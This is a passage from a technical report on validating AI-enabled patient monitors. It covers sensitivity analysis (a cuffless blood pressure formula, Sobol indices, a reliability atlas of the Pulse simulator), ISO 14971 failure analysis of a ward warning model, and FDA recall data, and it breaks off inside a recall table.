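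A sensible rule would depend on what the output is for. A device that reports a familiar quantity needs good technical validation and evidence that staff read it correctly. A device that prompts staff to treat patients who would otherwise go untreated needs a randomised comparison that measures at least what staff do and the harm from extra treatment. Deaths and organ injuries are harder to study because they are rare. With a control rate of 7%, as in the kidney trial, even a trial of 2,000 patients could reliably detect only a fall of about 40% or more, and detecting a 20% fall would take more than 9,000. Few makers could pay for that before their first sale. Hospital groups could run such a trial more cheaply after authorisation, by switching an alarm on ward by ward in random order and taking outcomes from routine records.

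TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reports that the FDA has begun selecting companies for a pilot programme on patient outcomes with digital health devices. Four companies were taking part in September 2026, including Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors.

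## Sensitivity analysis: what moves the model's output

A good accuracy study, or even a successful trial, may not show how a monitor behaves when a nurse places the sensor two centimetres off or when a patient's arteries are stiffer than anyone's in the study. Engineers find out by deliberately changing the model's inputs and parameters and measuring how much the output changes. This also shows them which input is most worth measuring more accurately.

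### Three meanings of "sensitivity"

Clinicians use "sensitivity" to mean the detection rate, as does the FDA in its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which lists sensitivity and specificity among the performance figures for the labelling.

Statisticians use "sensitivity analysis" to mean repeating a study's calculations under different assumptions. The model and its outputs stay the same, and only the way of counting changes. One example is the worst-case rerun that the FDA recommends for recordings that a quality filter rejects.

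Engineers also use "sensitivity analysis" to mean varying the model's inputs, which is what the term means from here on. A manufacturer that promises a reviewer a sensitivity analysis should say which kind it means, because even a complete statistical rerun doesn't show how a loose sensor affects the model's output.

### Local analysis: one input at a time

A model computes an output Y = f(x₁, …, xₚ) from p inputs. The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the change in Y per unit change in xᵢ while the other inputs stay fixed. Engineers can work it out on paper if the model has a formula. Otherwise, they estimate it by running the model at the normal inputs and again with xᵢ slightly changed, then dividing the change in output by the change in xᵢ.

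A large derivative matters little if the input is never far wrong. Engineers therefore multiply each derivative by the input's typical error σᵢ (a standard deviation), which gives a contribution in the units of the output:

cᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ| × σᵢ

If the errors are small and independent, they combine as squares:

total error = √(c₁² + c₂² + … + cₚ²)

Input i's share of the variance is cᵢ² divided by the square of the total. Because the contributions are squared, the largest one dominates, and halving a small one hardly changes the total.

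### A worked example: blood pressure from pulse transit time

Each heartbeat sends a pressure wave along the arteries. The wave travels faster in a stiff artery, and an artery becomes stiffer as the pressure inside it rises. A cuffless monitor can therefore time the wave between two points and convert the time into a pressure. Two equations do the conversion. The Moens-Korteweg equation, here in the form that *Pulse Wave Velocity Estimation in a Controlled In Vitro Vascular Model* uses, links the wave's speed to the artery wall:

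L / T = √(E h / (ρ d))

The Hughes equation describes how the wall stiffens with pressure:

E = E₀ e^(gP)

Putting the second into the first and solving for the pressure gives

P = (1/g) ln(ρ d L² / (E₀ h T²))

The symbols are:

- P, the blood pressure in mmHg;
- T, the pulse transit time, and L, the length of the path the wave travels;
- E, the elastic modulus (stiffness) of the wall material, and E₀, its value at zero pressure;
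- h, the thickness of the wall, and d, the inner diameter of the artery;
- ρ, the density of blood;
- g, a constant for how quickly the wall stiffens as pressure rises.

Engineers often set g to 0.017 per mmHg. According to *A Fast Multimodal Ectopic Beat Detection Method Applied for Blood Pressure Estimation*, this value comes from measurements Hughes and colleagues made on dog arteries.

For a path of 1 metre, a transit time of 200 ms and a blood density of 1,060 kg/m³, ρL²/T² is 26,500 pascals. If the wall term E₀h/d is 4,840 pascals, a value chosen to give a round result, the ratio inside the logarithm is 5.48, its logarithm is 1.70, and P is 1.70 / 0.017 = 100 mmHg.

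The derivatives are simple. For the transit time, ∂P/∂T = −2/(gT), or −0.59 mmHg per millisecond. For the path length, ∂P/∂L = 2/(gL), or 1.2 mmHg per centimetre. A relative error in the wall term changes P by that error divided by g. With errors of plausible size, the contributions are:

| Input | Assumed error | Contribution to the error in P | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit time T | 5 ms | 2.9 mmHg | 18% |
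| Path length L | 2% | 2.4 mmHg | 11% |
| Wall term E₀h/d | 10% | 5.9 mmHg | 71% |
| All three | | 7.0 mmHg | 100% |

If the maker removed the timing error completely, the total error would fall only from 7.0 to 6.3 mmHg, so a better clock is a poor investment.

The total is only slightly below the 8 mmHg that ISO 81060-2 allows for the scatter of all readings. Since errors combine as squares, the sources missing from the table, including movement, the error of the reference measurement and any error in g, must together contribute no more than 3.9 mmHg to stay within the limit. Averaging three readings lowers the total only to 6.6 mmHg, because the timing error varies from beat to beat but the errors in path length and wall term are the same each time for a given patient.

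The 10% for the wall term is optimistic, since a wrist monitor doesn't measure the wall. *Wearable Blood Pressure Sensing Based on Transmission Coefficient Scattering* gives the ratio of wall thickness to radius in healthy people as 0.08 to about 0.22. Two people at opposite ends of that range, with the same true pressure and no other differences, would get estimates about 60 mmHg apart. The formula can't meet an 8 mmHg limit with a population average for the wall, so it needs some kind of calibration for each patient.

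### What an error in g adds

The table treats g as exact. If the other inputs stay fixed, P is inversely proportional to g, so a 1% error in g changes a pressure of 100 mmHg by about 1 mmHg. A 4% error would use up the remaining allowance. A 10% error would raise the total error from 7 to about 12 mmHg and make g the largest source. An error that large seems likely, because the value of g comes from dogs and because, as *Real-Time Cuffless Continuous Blood Pressure Estimation Using Deep Learning Model* notes, g is greater in stiffer arteries. It will therefore differ between a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old.

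Most cuffless devices avoid much of this by starting from a cuff reading. If the cuff shows P₀ when the transit time is T₀, the formula becomes

P = P₀ − (2/g) ln(T / T₀)

The path length and the wall term have dropped out. Any error in them cancels as long as it stays constant.

| Source of error | Without a cuff reading | After a cuff reading |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms in each transit time | 2.9 mmHg | 4.2 mmHg, since T and T₀ both have errors |
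| 2% in path length | 2.4 mmHg | Cancels |
| 10% in the wall term, constant | 5.9 mmHg | Cancels |
| 10% change in the wall term since the cuff reading | 5.9 mmHg | 5.9 mmHg |
| 10% in g | 10 mmHg at a pressure of 100 | 2 mmHg on a change of 20 |
| Error of the cuff reading | None | Adds in full |

Calibration completely changes the ranking. The artery wall then matters only if it changes after the cuff reading, and it does, because muscle in the wall tightens and relaxes. *From Elastic to Viscoelastic* (2026) attributes much of the calibration drift in everyday use to purely elastic models leaving out this vascular tone and blood flow. The survey *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG* (2026) lists sensor contact and movement as other factors that alter pulse timing without any change in pressure. The FDA's stability test for cuffless devices checks for this kind of drift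 by repeating the comparison weeks after set-up.

The ranking can also help the maker find a remedy. If the artery wall is the problem, the maker can try to measure it. *Bio-Impedance Sensor for Real-Time Artery Diameter Waveform Assessment* proposes an additional sensor that would track the artery's elasticity and recalibrate the device when it changes.

*A Non-Invasive Continuous Blood Pressure Estimation Approach Based on Machine Learning* starts timing at the ECG's R-peak, the spike that marks the heart's electrical signal to contract. After that spike, the heart needs a moment to build up enough pressure to push blood out. If this delay grows by 10 ms while the arteries stay the same, the formula's blood pressure estimate falls by about 6 mmHg.

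Some errors don't show up in a sensitivity analysis. The version of the Moens-Korteweg equation in *Validation of New and Existing Decision Rules* uses the artery's inner radius where other papers use its diameter. With the same value for the wall stiffness, that factor of two lowers every uncalibrated estimate by ln 2 / 0.017, or 41 mmHg. The derivatives for T and L are identical in both versions, so the table of contributions would look the same, and only a comparison with a reference measurement would reveal the difference. A sensitivity analysis also misses model-form error, such as leaving out the viscosity of the artery wall, because engineers can't vary something that isn't in the equation.

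### Global analysis: Sobol indices

A partial derivative describes the model near one point. A 5 ms error in transit time changes the output by 2.9 mmHg when the transit time is 200 ms, but by 3.9 mmHg when it is 150 ms. Derivatives are also inaccurate when errors are large. If the true wall term is half the assumed value, the linear calculation gives an error of 29 mmHg, whereas the formula gives 41 mmHg.

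Global analysis varies all inputs at once over their whole ranges. The usual measures are the Sobol indices, which divide the variance of the output among the inputs. For input k there are two of them:

first-order index: Sₖ = Var(E[Y | Xₖ]) / Var(Y)

total index: Sₖᵗᵒᵗ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xₖ)] / Var(Y)

Here E means the average and the vertical bar means "given". The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we knew the true value of Xₖ. The total index is the share that would remain if we knew every input except Xₖ. The difference between them is the share due to Xₖ's interactions with other inputs. If an alarm score is the product of two independent inputs that each average zero, both first-order indices are 0 and both total indices are 1, because knowing only one input doesn't change the expected score.

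Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, describe the standard way to estimate the indices by random sampling:

1. Choose a probability distribution for each of the p inputs. Draw N random sets of inputs as the rows of a table A, and another N as a table B.
2. For each input k, make a copy of A and replace its column k with column k of B. Call this table Cₖ.
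3. Run the model on every row of all the tables, which takes N(p + 2) runs.
4. For the first-order index, average f(B) × (f(Cₖ) − f(A)) over the rows. For the total index, take half the average of (f(A) − f(Cₖ))². Divide each result by the variance of the output.

For the uncalibrated transit-time formula with g fixed, taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the inputs don't interact. The first-order and total indices are therefore equal, and for errors this small they match the shares in the table. If g is also uncertain by 10%, it accounts for about 67% of the variance at 100 mmHg, the wall term for 23%, the timing for 6%, the path length for 4%, and interactions for the remaining 0.3%. With four inputs and N = 1,000, the analysis takes 6,000 runs, which is quick for a formula this short.

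When a simulator is too slow to analyse directly, engineers can fit a fast approximation, called a surrogate, and analyse that instead. In *From Heat Stress to Perception*, Hammoud, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted polynomials to three indices of heat stress with an error of about 0.5%, then calculated the Sobol indices directly from the polynomials' coefficients. The Sobol indices describe the surrogate, so their accuracy depends on how well it fits the simulator.

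### How correlation and assumed ranges change the ranking

The full set of Sobol indices is guaranteed to sum to one only if the inputs are independent. Vital signs are not independent. For example, in a bleeding patient, heart rate tends to rise as blood pressure falls.

Suppose an alarm score equals the heart rate minus half the oxygen saturation, both on standardised scales and unrelated to each other. Blood pressure is not in the formula, but its correlation with heart rate is −0.8. The first-order index is then 51% for blood pressure and 20% for oxygen saturation. Someone reading this ranking would conclude that the alarm responds to blood pressure, although a faulty blood pressure reading could not change it at all. The total index for blood pressure is zero. A first-order index far above the total index is a warning sign of correlated inputs, because the first-order index can never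 exceed the total index when inputs are independent.

Sampling the vital signs independently avoids the false ranking but creates impossible patients, such as one whose diastolic pressure is above the systolic. A model's response to such patients is of little interest. A practical compromise is to vary closely related signs together and report one sensitivity index for the group.

Correlated errors also change the total. A large person tends to have a longer arm and wider arteries than the device assumes, and the two errors shift the estimate in the same direction in the transit-time formula. If the errors in path length and wall term had a correlation of 0.5, the total in the worked example would rise from 7.0 to 7.9 mmHg, almost at the limit.

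The assumed ranges matter just as much. If a maker claimed an error of 3% for the wall term instead of 10%, the same calculation would attribute 50% of the variance to timing, 32% to path length and only 18% to the wall, reversing the ranking.

Hart and Gremaud note that engineers usually choose these distributions from limited data or knowledge. Their method searches for the change in the assumed distributions that would alter an index most. It recomputes the index by reweighting the existing runs, so the model doesn't have to be run again. A manufacturer can use the method to report how much each index could plausibly change.

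Rankings of inputs also depend on the population and the output. Hammoud and colleagues compared heat-stress indices, which estimate the strain on the body, with interviewees' reports of how hot they felt. The relative importance of temperature, humidity, wind and radiation differed between the two, and for reported sensation it also varied with the climate. A patient-monitoring company could face the same problem if it analysed a model on surgical patients and then sold it for home use.

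### Large neural networks

A small network might take in eight seconds of signal at 100 samples a second, or 800 inputs. Computing Sobol indices for all of them with N = 1,000 would take 802,000 runs. A fast computer can manage that, but neighbouring samples are almost perfectly correlated, and nobody needs to know the importance of a single sample. With longer recordings or several signals, computing time also becomes a serious problem.

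*Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (Portone, Debusschere and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for neural networks with more than 10,000 inputs. It uses existing input-output pairs. For each input, it sorts the pairs into bins by the value of that input and compares the variance of the output inside the bins with the overall variance. The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of inputs. However, the method covers only first-order indices, because total indices need far more samples. This is a serious gap for a heart-rhythm detector, which depends on the intervals between beats and therefore on combinations of inputs. The estimates can also be noisy. In a test with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 samples, the estimated indices added up to far more than 1, the theoretical maximum, and the team had to devise a filter to remove the spurious ones.

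Engineers more often use simpler tests:

- **Input perturbation:** they add noise, shift the signal or change its strength, and measure the change in the output. If they do this one disturbance at a time, they miss combinations, such as a weak signal during movement.
- **Occlusion:** they blank out part of the signal and see whether the output changes. If the same information is present in ten heartbeats, removing any one changes nothing, so every beat looks unimportant. A blanked stretch may also look to the network like a detached sensor or a stopped heart.
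- **Attribution:** they calculate a score for each input sample. Some methods use the gradient, which is local analysis again. Others, such as SHAP, divide the difference between the output and a baseline among the inputs, so the scores depend on the baseline.

Gradients can understate the importance of inputs when the predicted probability p is close to 0 or 1. The gradient of p contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so inputs can look about 25 times less important at p = 0.99 because of this factor alone.

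Attribution scores are also easy to over-interpret. They show which parts of one recording affected one output, but not how wrong those parts are likely to be, so they can't replace the assumed errors in the transit-time table. The FDA warns that explainability tools can significantly mislead users unless makers design them well and validate them for the people who will see them.

A better option is for the maker to write a small program that disturbs real recordings in physically meaningful ways, with settings for movement noise, signal strength, sensor delay, drift and missing data. A full Sobol analysis with these five settings as inputs and N = 1,000 takes 7,000 runs per recording. It ranks the settings by their effect on the model's output, in terms that a nurse or reviewer would understand. The method works for a network of any size, which removes part of the advantage that people claim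 for small models.

The rest of the sensitivity analysis concerns the patient. An engineer can raise the arterial stiffness in the transit-time formula by 10% and calculate how the result changes. Making the same change to a recorded signal requires a physical model of how stiffness affects the signal.

### The reliability atlas of the Pulse engine

Physiology simulators let researchers vary the simulated patient. Pulse, an open-source simulator maintained by the company Kitware, represents the heart, blood vessels, lungs and other systems as connected circuits and calculates their state every 20 milliseconds. Teachers use it to train clinicians, and researchers use it to generate data for machine-learning models. According to its maintainers, nobody on the project had carried out a formal sensitivity analysis.

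Nanini, Wiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes*, published one in October. They varied seven settings:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Heart rate | 50–110 beats per minute |
| Systolic pressure | 90–120 mmHg |
| Diastolic pressure | 60–80 mmHg |
| Breathing rate | 8–20 per minute |
| Tidal volume (air per breath) | 300–800 mL |
| Oxygen in the inhaled air | 21–100% |
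| Pressure that the ventilator keeps in the lungs between breaths | 0–20 cmH₂O |

The sensitivity analysis covered six outputs, including mean arterial pressure and the oxygen and carbon dioxide in the blood. The simulated patients were a man and a woman, each with healthy lungs or with mild, moderate or severe acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a form of lung failure.

The team used the Morris method, which needs fewer model runs than Sobol indices. It starts from a random combination of settings and changes one setting at a time until all seven have changed, which takes eight runs. Dividing each change in the output by the size of the step gives an "elementary effect". The team ranked the settings by the average size of these effects, written μ*, and used their spread to check whether a setting's effect is nonlinear or depends on the other settings. With 20 random starts for each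 of the eight patients, the analysis took 20 × 8 × 8 = 1,280 runs.

In each of the 48 combinations of patient and output, the three most influential settings accounted for at least 66% of the summed μ*, with a median of 93%. Systolic pressure had the largest effect on mean arterial pressure in every patient. The oxygen setting had the largest effect on blood oxygen in mild and moderate ARDS.

The failures are more informative than the ranking. Nanini and colleagues checked every run for four faults that they had defined beforehand: a rejected setting, a crash of the numerical solver, an implausible result, and an output that did not settle. Pulse rejected no settings, and an audit found that it had read in every submitted value exactly. But only 663 of the 1,280 runs, or 52%, were free of all four faults. The team traced three of the problems:

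| Problem | Runs | Likely cause | Result of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The volume of air changed from breath to breath | 20.6% | The simulated patient's own efforts triggered the ventilator out of step | With a fixed trigger, the median variation fell from 35% to 1.6% in 64 reruns |
| Blood oxygen was above the plausibility limit of 600 mmHg | 34 | Almost pure oxygen, and a recording too short for the level to settle | After 300 seconds instead of 120, 40 of 44 healthy-lung reruns settled, at a median of 643 mmHg |
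| The solver found no solution | 20, all with the male body | The male body's larger blood volume | With a smaller blood volume, none of the 20 failed |

None of these fixes is complete. Three of the 40 settled oxygen values were above 1,400 mmHg, which is impossible at sea level, where air pressure is 760 mmHg. Eight of the 20 rescued male runs still had another fault.

Discarding faulty runs also distorted the sensitivity analysis. The Morris method compares pairs of neighbouring runs, and the team dropped any pair in which either run had a fault. For three of the eight patients, this left no valid pair for the oxygen setting, so it had no index. When the team used a looser filter that kept runs whose outputs had not settled, the oxygen setting ranked first for blood oxygen in all three. A reader who took the blank cells for zeros would have dismissed the most important input. Many of the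 other indices also rest on few pairs. The top-ranked settings had a median of 7 usable pairs out of 20, and in nine cases only one. The top-ranked setting was the same under both filters in all 30 combinations the team could compare, but the order of second and third place changed in 11.

The spread of the effects suggested that interactions or nonlinearity were common. The team had planned a Sobol analysis for this case, but it would have needed 3,584 to 6,144 further runs against a budget of 1,500, and they did not run it. The atlas therefore can't separate interactions from plain nonlinearity.

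The strict filter also creates a problem for a company that trains a monitor on simulated patients. It kept only 91 of the 320 runs with healthy lungs but 266 of the 320 with moderate ARDS, so a filtered training set would contain too few healthy people. Using the unfiltered runs would create a different problem, because the solver crashes affected only men and a model could learn a difference between the sexes that exists only in the software.

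The atlas covers only one version of Pulse, 4.3.1, and a newer version has revised physiology. Both bodies are lean 18-year-olds. Nanini and colleagues did not compare the results with real patients, so a run without faults is internally consistent but may still be wrong. Within those limits the work is careful. A co-author repeated all 1,280 runs on a different computer and got identical results. The team also changed the rule for their colour-coded summary after registering it, and reported a sensitivity analysis, in the statistical sense, of that change. It showed that a literal reading of the original rule would turn 26 of the summary's 29 yellow cells red.

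### Where regulators ask for it

The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices uses the term "sensitivity analysis" for the worst-case rerun of rejected recordings. Its requests for robustness tests, precision studies and labelling about lost inputs only imply that inputs should be varied. The appendix on validation is the most explicit, noting that an image classifier may respond to a shifted or rotated picture, a change in light or random noise. Similar disturbances affect a light sensor on the wrist when it slips or when sunlight reaches it.

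The request for sensitivity analysis is more explicit for physics-based models. The FDA's final guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), follows the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' V&V 40 standard, which includes quantification of sensitivities among the factors for judging a model. In an FDA webinar of the same title, Pathmanathan (2024) listed uncertainty quantification as one kind of evidence and said the guidance does not cover standalone data-driven models. A manufacturer that builds a model on an equation may therefore face a more formal request than one that trains a neural network for the same purpose, although the equation is much easier to analyse.

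In Europe, a sensitivity analysis is a natural way to answer the notified bodies' question about inputs outside the specification and to help meet the AI Act's robustness requirement.

Pathmanathan describes the FDA's credibility framework as not prescriptive, and the guidance does not set the level of credibility a submission needs. Reviewers will therefore look at the choices behind the numbers. In the transit-time example, the most important choice is the 10% for the wall term, and a manufacturer should be able to say which patients and measurements it came from.

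## Failure analysis: how a model goes wrong and what harm follows

A sensitivity analysis gives the size of an error, such as 6 mmHg for an artery wall 10% stiffer than assumed. The same error may be harmless for a healthy person at home but delay treatment for a bleeding patient. In a failure analysis, engineers trace each error from its cause to its effect on the patient and work out what could prevent the harm.

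### From failure mode to harm

Device makers in both markets manage risk under ISO 14971. The current edition is ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), which ISO confirmed in March 2025. It defines hazard, hazardous situation and harm, and engineers put the failure mode in front of them:

| Link | Meaning | Example on a ward |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | A specific way in which the model or its inputs can go wrong | The oxygen sensor slips and the software keeps the last good reading |
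| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A risk score that is falsely low |
| Hazardous situation | A circumstance that exposes people to the hazard | The patient's oxygen falls while the nurse relies on the score |
| Harm | Injury or damage to health | A cardiac arrest that earlier treatment would have prevented |

Teams often argue about where the hazard begins. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, gives the example of software that displays the wrong medication because of a bug. The bug, the wrong display and the wrong medication all fit ISO's definition of a hazard. One solution, used in the table, is to call only the last step before the hazardous situation a hazard and everything earlier a cause.

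Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Outsourced Pharma (2021) explains how an annex to the standard splits the probability in two:

probability of harm = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose a falsely low score coincides with a real deterioration in 1 of 1,000 hospital stays, and a quarter of those patients are harmed. The probability of harm is then 1 in 4,000 per stay, or five patients a year in a hospital with 20,000 annual stays.

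ISO requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the levels, so a risk of harming five patients a year could be acceptable at one company and unacceptable at another. The FDA recommends that manufacturers document their criteria before they first evaluate the risks, which makes it harder to adjust the criteria to fit the results.

Hazards can also arise when nothing has failed. The FDA expects makers to look for them in normal conditions as well as fault conditions. A list of failure modes would omit the hazard of a monitor that works as specified but alarms so often that nurses stop responding.

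### Guidance for machine learning

ISO 14971 has no rules specific to machine learning. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body, first addressed this gap with CR34971, the report that the FDA's draft guidance recommends. AAMI followed it in 2023 with a technical report, TIR34971. In June, ISO (2026) published the international successor, ISO/TS 24971-2, which draws on TIR34971.

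ISO's final draft guidance (2026) helps makers apply the existing ISO 14971 process to topics such as training data, unwanted bias and information security. It adds no requirements to that standard and creates no separate process, and its annexes give examples of hazards. It excludes large language models and generative AI, so a feature that uses them to write a summary of a patient's night is outside its scope.

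Two pieces of its advice are useful for any monitor. Makers should set the device's acceptance criteria at the start of development, and the risk team should include people who understand model training, hospital IT, software testing, usability and clinical work. A data scientist may not know that nurses silence an oxygen alarm while they wash a patient, or that they sometimes forget to switch it back on.

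### Two methods for finding failures

ISO/TR 24971 (ISO, 2020), the general guidance on ISO 14971, includes an annex on risk analysis techniques, two of which work in opposite directions.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list every part of the system, including the sensor, the wireless link, the connection to the laboratory, the model and the alarm. For each part, they ask how and why it can fail, how the failure would harm the patient and how anyone would notice. Many teams also score each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and rank the failures by the product of the three scores. This ranking can mislead because a fatal failure that is rare and easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a frequent nuisance that is hard to detect scores 2 × 6 × 6 = 72.

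FMEA considers one failure at a time and cannot model combinations, as MedDeviceGuide points out. Fault tree analysis can, because it starts from the harm and works down to the combinations of events that could produce it. Take as the top event that a ward patient deteriorates and nobody responds for an hour. Two things must happen together: staff do not act on a warning, and they do not notice the deterioration by themselves. Any one of four events is enough to cause the first (the probabilities are invented):

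| Event during a deterioration | Probability |
|---|---|
| The sensor shows a false normal reading | 3% |
| A missing laboratory value lowers the score | 4% |
| The model misjudges an untypical patient | 8% |
| The alarm sounds but staff ignore it | 10% |

If the events are independent, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.90, or 23%. Suppose staff miss 20% of deteriorations on their own. The probability of the top event is then 0.23 × 0.20, or 4.6%, compared with 20% without the monitor.

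That last multiplication is valid only if the nurses remain as watchful as before. If they check patients less because they trust the monitor, and overlook 50% of the deteriorations it misses, the probability rises to 11%. A single cause can also defeat both safeguards. For example, a slipped sensor that shows a normal oxygen level misleads both the model and the nurse who looks at the screen.

Over-reliance can cancel the whole benefit of a weak model. The Epic sepsis model, for example, missed 67% of patients with sepsis. If staff without the model overlook 20% of such patients, staff and model together would miss 13%. But if the lack of an alarm reassures staff so much that they overlook 30%, the two together would miss 20%, the same as staff without the model, even if staff responded to every alarm.

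### Rating severity when the probability is unknown

Engineers can estimate how often a sensor cable breaks by testing many cables, because cables wear out at different times. A software defect is systematic, meaning that every copy contains it and fails in the same way whenever the same conditions occur. Ten thousand hours without a failure may only mean that those conditions have not yet arisen. The FDA (1999) concluded that traditional statistical methods cannot determine the probability of software failures, and that makers should focus on the severity of the resulting harm.

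The FDA's current software guidance keeps much of this reasoning. The agency warns that unrealistically low probabilities lead to unsuitable controls, and it advises makers to set the probability of a software failure to 1 when they cannot estimate it. The probability of harm can be lower. For example, if a bug can swap two patients' results, the maker assumes that it will, but can still estimate how often one of the two would be deteriorating at the time and how often a nurse would notice.

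Severity also determines how much software documentation the FDA expects. The FDA's *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software* (2005), since superseded, used three levels and placed vital-sign alarms for life-threatening situations in the highest, "Major". The agency now uses two levels and recommends "Enhanced" documentation if a flaw could create a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury, judged before any risk controls are considered.

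In effect, the FDA counted the anaesthetist as a risk control for the Hypotension Prediction Index. A maker could argue the same about the clinicians using a ward monitor, but the argument would be weaker because an anaesthetist stays beside one patient, whereas a night nurse may not see a patient for hours.

Machine learning complicates the rule, because some of its failures have a measurable rate. If a model misses 15 of 100 events in a sound test, 15% is a fair estimate of how often it will miss events in similar patients, and the upper end of the confidence interval is a more cautious estimate. The estimate does not cover defects in the surrounding code, and it can be wrong if the data in use differ from the test data. A maker should use the measured rate for the model's ordinary errors and assume a probability of 1 for code defects whose probability it cannot estimate.

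### Six failures of a ward warning model

A ward might use a model that scores every patient once an hour from their heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen and latest blood lactate, a substance that often builds up when tissues lack oxygen. An alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold.

| Failure | Cause | Effect | Detection | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing laboratory value | Lost sample or broken link to the laboratory | Software assumes a normal value and the score is too low | Software tracks the age of the last result | Mark the score as incomplete |
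| Displaced sensor | Patient moves or adhesive loosens | Frozen or wrong reading; missed or false alarm | Signal-quality check; comparison with a second sensor | Withhold the score and sound a technical alarm |
| Changed unit of measurement | Laboratory switches lactate from mg/dL to mmol/L | High lactate looks normal | Sudden change in the ward's median value | Accept only values that carry a unit, and convert them |
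| Untypical patient | Too few similar patients in the training data | Score stays low during a deterioration | Subgroup tests; review of missed cases | Retrain with more such patients, or exclude them in the instructions |
| Alarm overload | Low threshold and rare events | Staff respond late or not at all | Alarm counts and response times | Raise the threshold; merge repeated alarms |
| Staff defer to a silent monitor | Staff take silence to mean that the patient is well | Fewer checks, so nobody notices a missed case | Frequency of checks before and after installation | Keep scheduled rounds; display the time of the last valid score |

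A missing laboratory value can lead a model to underestimate a patient's risk. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they are worried, so most patients without a result in the training data were well. A model can learn from this to treat a missing result as a sign of low risk. It may then make the same inference when a sample is lost, even though the doctor was worried enough to order the test.

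A change in laboratory units can cause obvious false alarms or hide serious illness, depending on its direction. One mmol/L of lactate is about 9 mg/dL. If the model is built for mmol/L and the laboratory starts to send mg/dL, every value is about nine times too high, alarms sound across the ward and staff contact the manufacturer that day. If the model is built for mg/dL and the laboratory starts to send mmol/L, a worrying 4 mmol/L arrives as "4" and is processed as 4 mg/dL, close to the bottom of the normal range. A check that rejects values below 3 mg/dL would then discard most healthy patients' results and accept those of the sickest. The large number of rejections would be a clear warning, provided that the software reports them.

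Unusual patients are hard to spot because each of their readings may look ordinary. For example, beta-blockers, which are common heart drugs, keep the heart rate low. A patient who takes them may have a heart rate of 75 beats per minute during heavy bleeding, while the model associates such bleeding with a rate of 120. A range check would not flag 75 because it is a normal heart rate. The manufacturer could add beta-blocker use as a model input, but this would help only if the hospital's medication records are reliable and reach the software in time.

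Alarm overload can occur even when the model has no fault. A monitor as accurate as the one in the earlier 1,000-window example raises 47 false alarms a day on a ward with 20 beds. If each takes five minutes to check, nurses spend almost four hours a day on them. Raising the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms makes the monitor miss more events. ISO 14971 has a separate clause on risks like this, which arise from the control measures themselves.

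The reverse problem occurs when staff defer to a silent monitor. Silence can mean that the patient is well, that the sensor has fallen off, that the model has misjudged the patient or that the server is down. If the monitor displays the time of the last valid score, staff can tell when the sensor is off or the server is down. The display can't reveal a misjudgement, so only the nurse's own rounds protect the patient in that case.

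The FDA prioritizes design changes over protective measures such as automatic checks and alarms, and both over information such as warnings and training. Requiring a unit with every laboratory value is a design change, and a technical alarm for a loose sensor is a protective measure. For atypical patients and staff who trust the model too much, makers may be able to provide little more than information, so the failures that are hardest to detect may have the weakest controls.

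Makers should verify that each control exists and that it reduces the risk. It takes a minute to test how the software handles a value without a unit, but testing whether training keeps nurses watchful requires observing them after months of routine use.

Team-NB and IG-NB also ask about cases that could be added to the table, including use by people other than the specified users and products with several models. For example, if a monitor uses one model to judge signal quality and another to predict deterioration, the first could be too strict and reject good data that the second needs.

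### How complete a list of failures can be

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works best when each part has a function that someone can describe. An engineer can say what happens if a battery fails, or if the path length in the transit-time formula is 2% too long. A single weight in a neural network has no meaning by itself, so an engineer can't fill in an FMEA row for it.

Engineers therefore treat the network as one part and list what can go wrong with its output. A score can be too high, too low, late, missing, or correct but misread. This list is nearly complete, but it is little help because it does not include which patients or signals cause each failure.

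Most causes of failure lie outside the network. Five of the six rows in the ward table concern the laboratory, the sensor, the alarm setting or the staff. These causes apply to a three-parameter formula as much as to a network with millions of weights. They are no easier to find for the smaller model, because a good team can think of them without looking inside either one.

The row on untypical patients is the exception. Some failure modes of an equation are visible in the equation itself. A doctor might predict that beta-blockers will cause errors in a network, but no one could deduce that the network has learned to recognise a brand of sensor. Testers have to find that kind of failure, which they can do only if the test data contain the relevant cases.

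Failures that affect rare types of patient are hard to find by testing. If a certain type makes up 1 in 1,000 patients, a test on 500 patients has a 39% chance of including at least one. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 3,000 patients. Even then, testers would see a single missed event as bad luck and would need several similar ones to recognise a pattern.

Makers can estimate how much their list omits with a method that statisticians call the Good-Turing estimate:

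chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / all failures seen

Suppose testers collect 40 failures and sort them into 12 types, 6 of which occurred only once. The chance that the next failure will be of a type not on the list is about 6/40, or 15%. This estimate depends on how testers define the types and holds only for patients and hospitals like those in the test, but it is more informative than a claim that the list is complete, which no maker of a large network could support.

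### Recalls of authorised AI devices

Recalls are the best-documented evidence of failures in use. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices that the FDA had authorised with the agency's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%. Some devices had several recalls, and the team counted 182 recall events in all:

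| Cause given by the maker | Recall events | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement errors | 109 | 935,063 |
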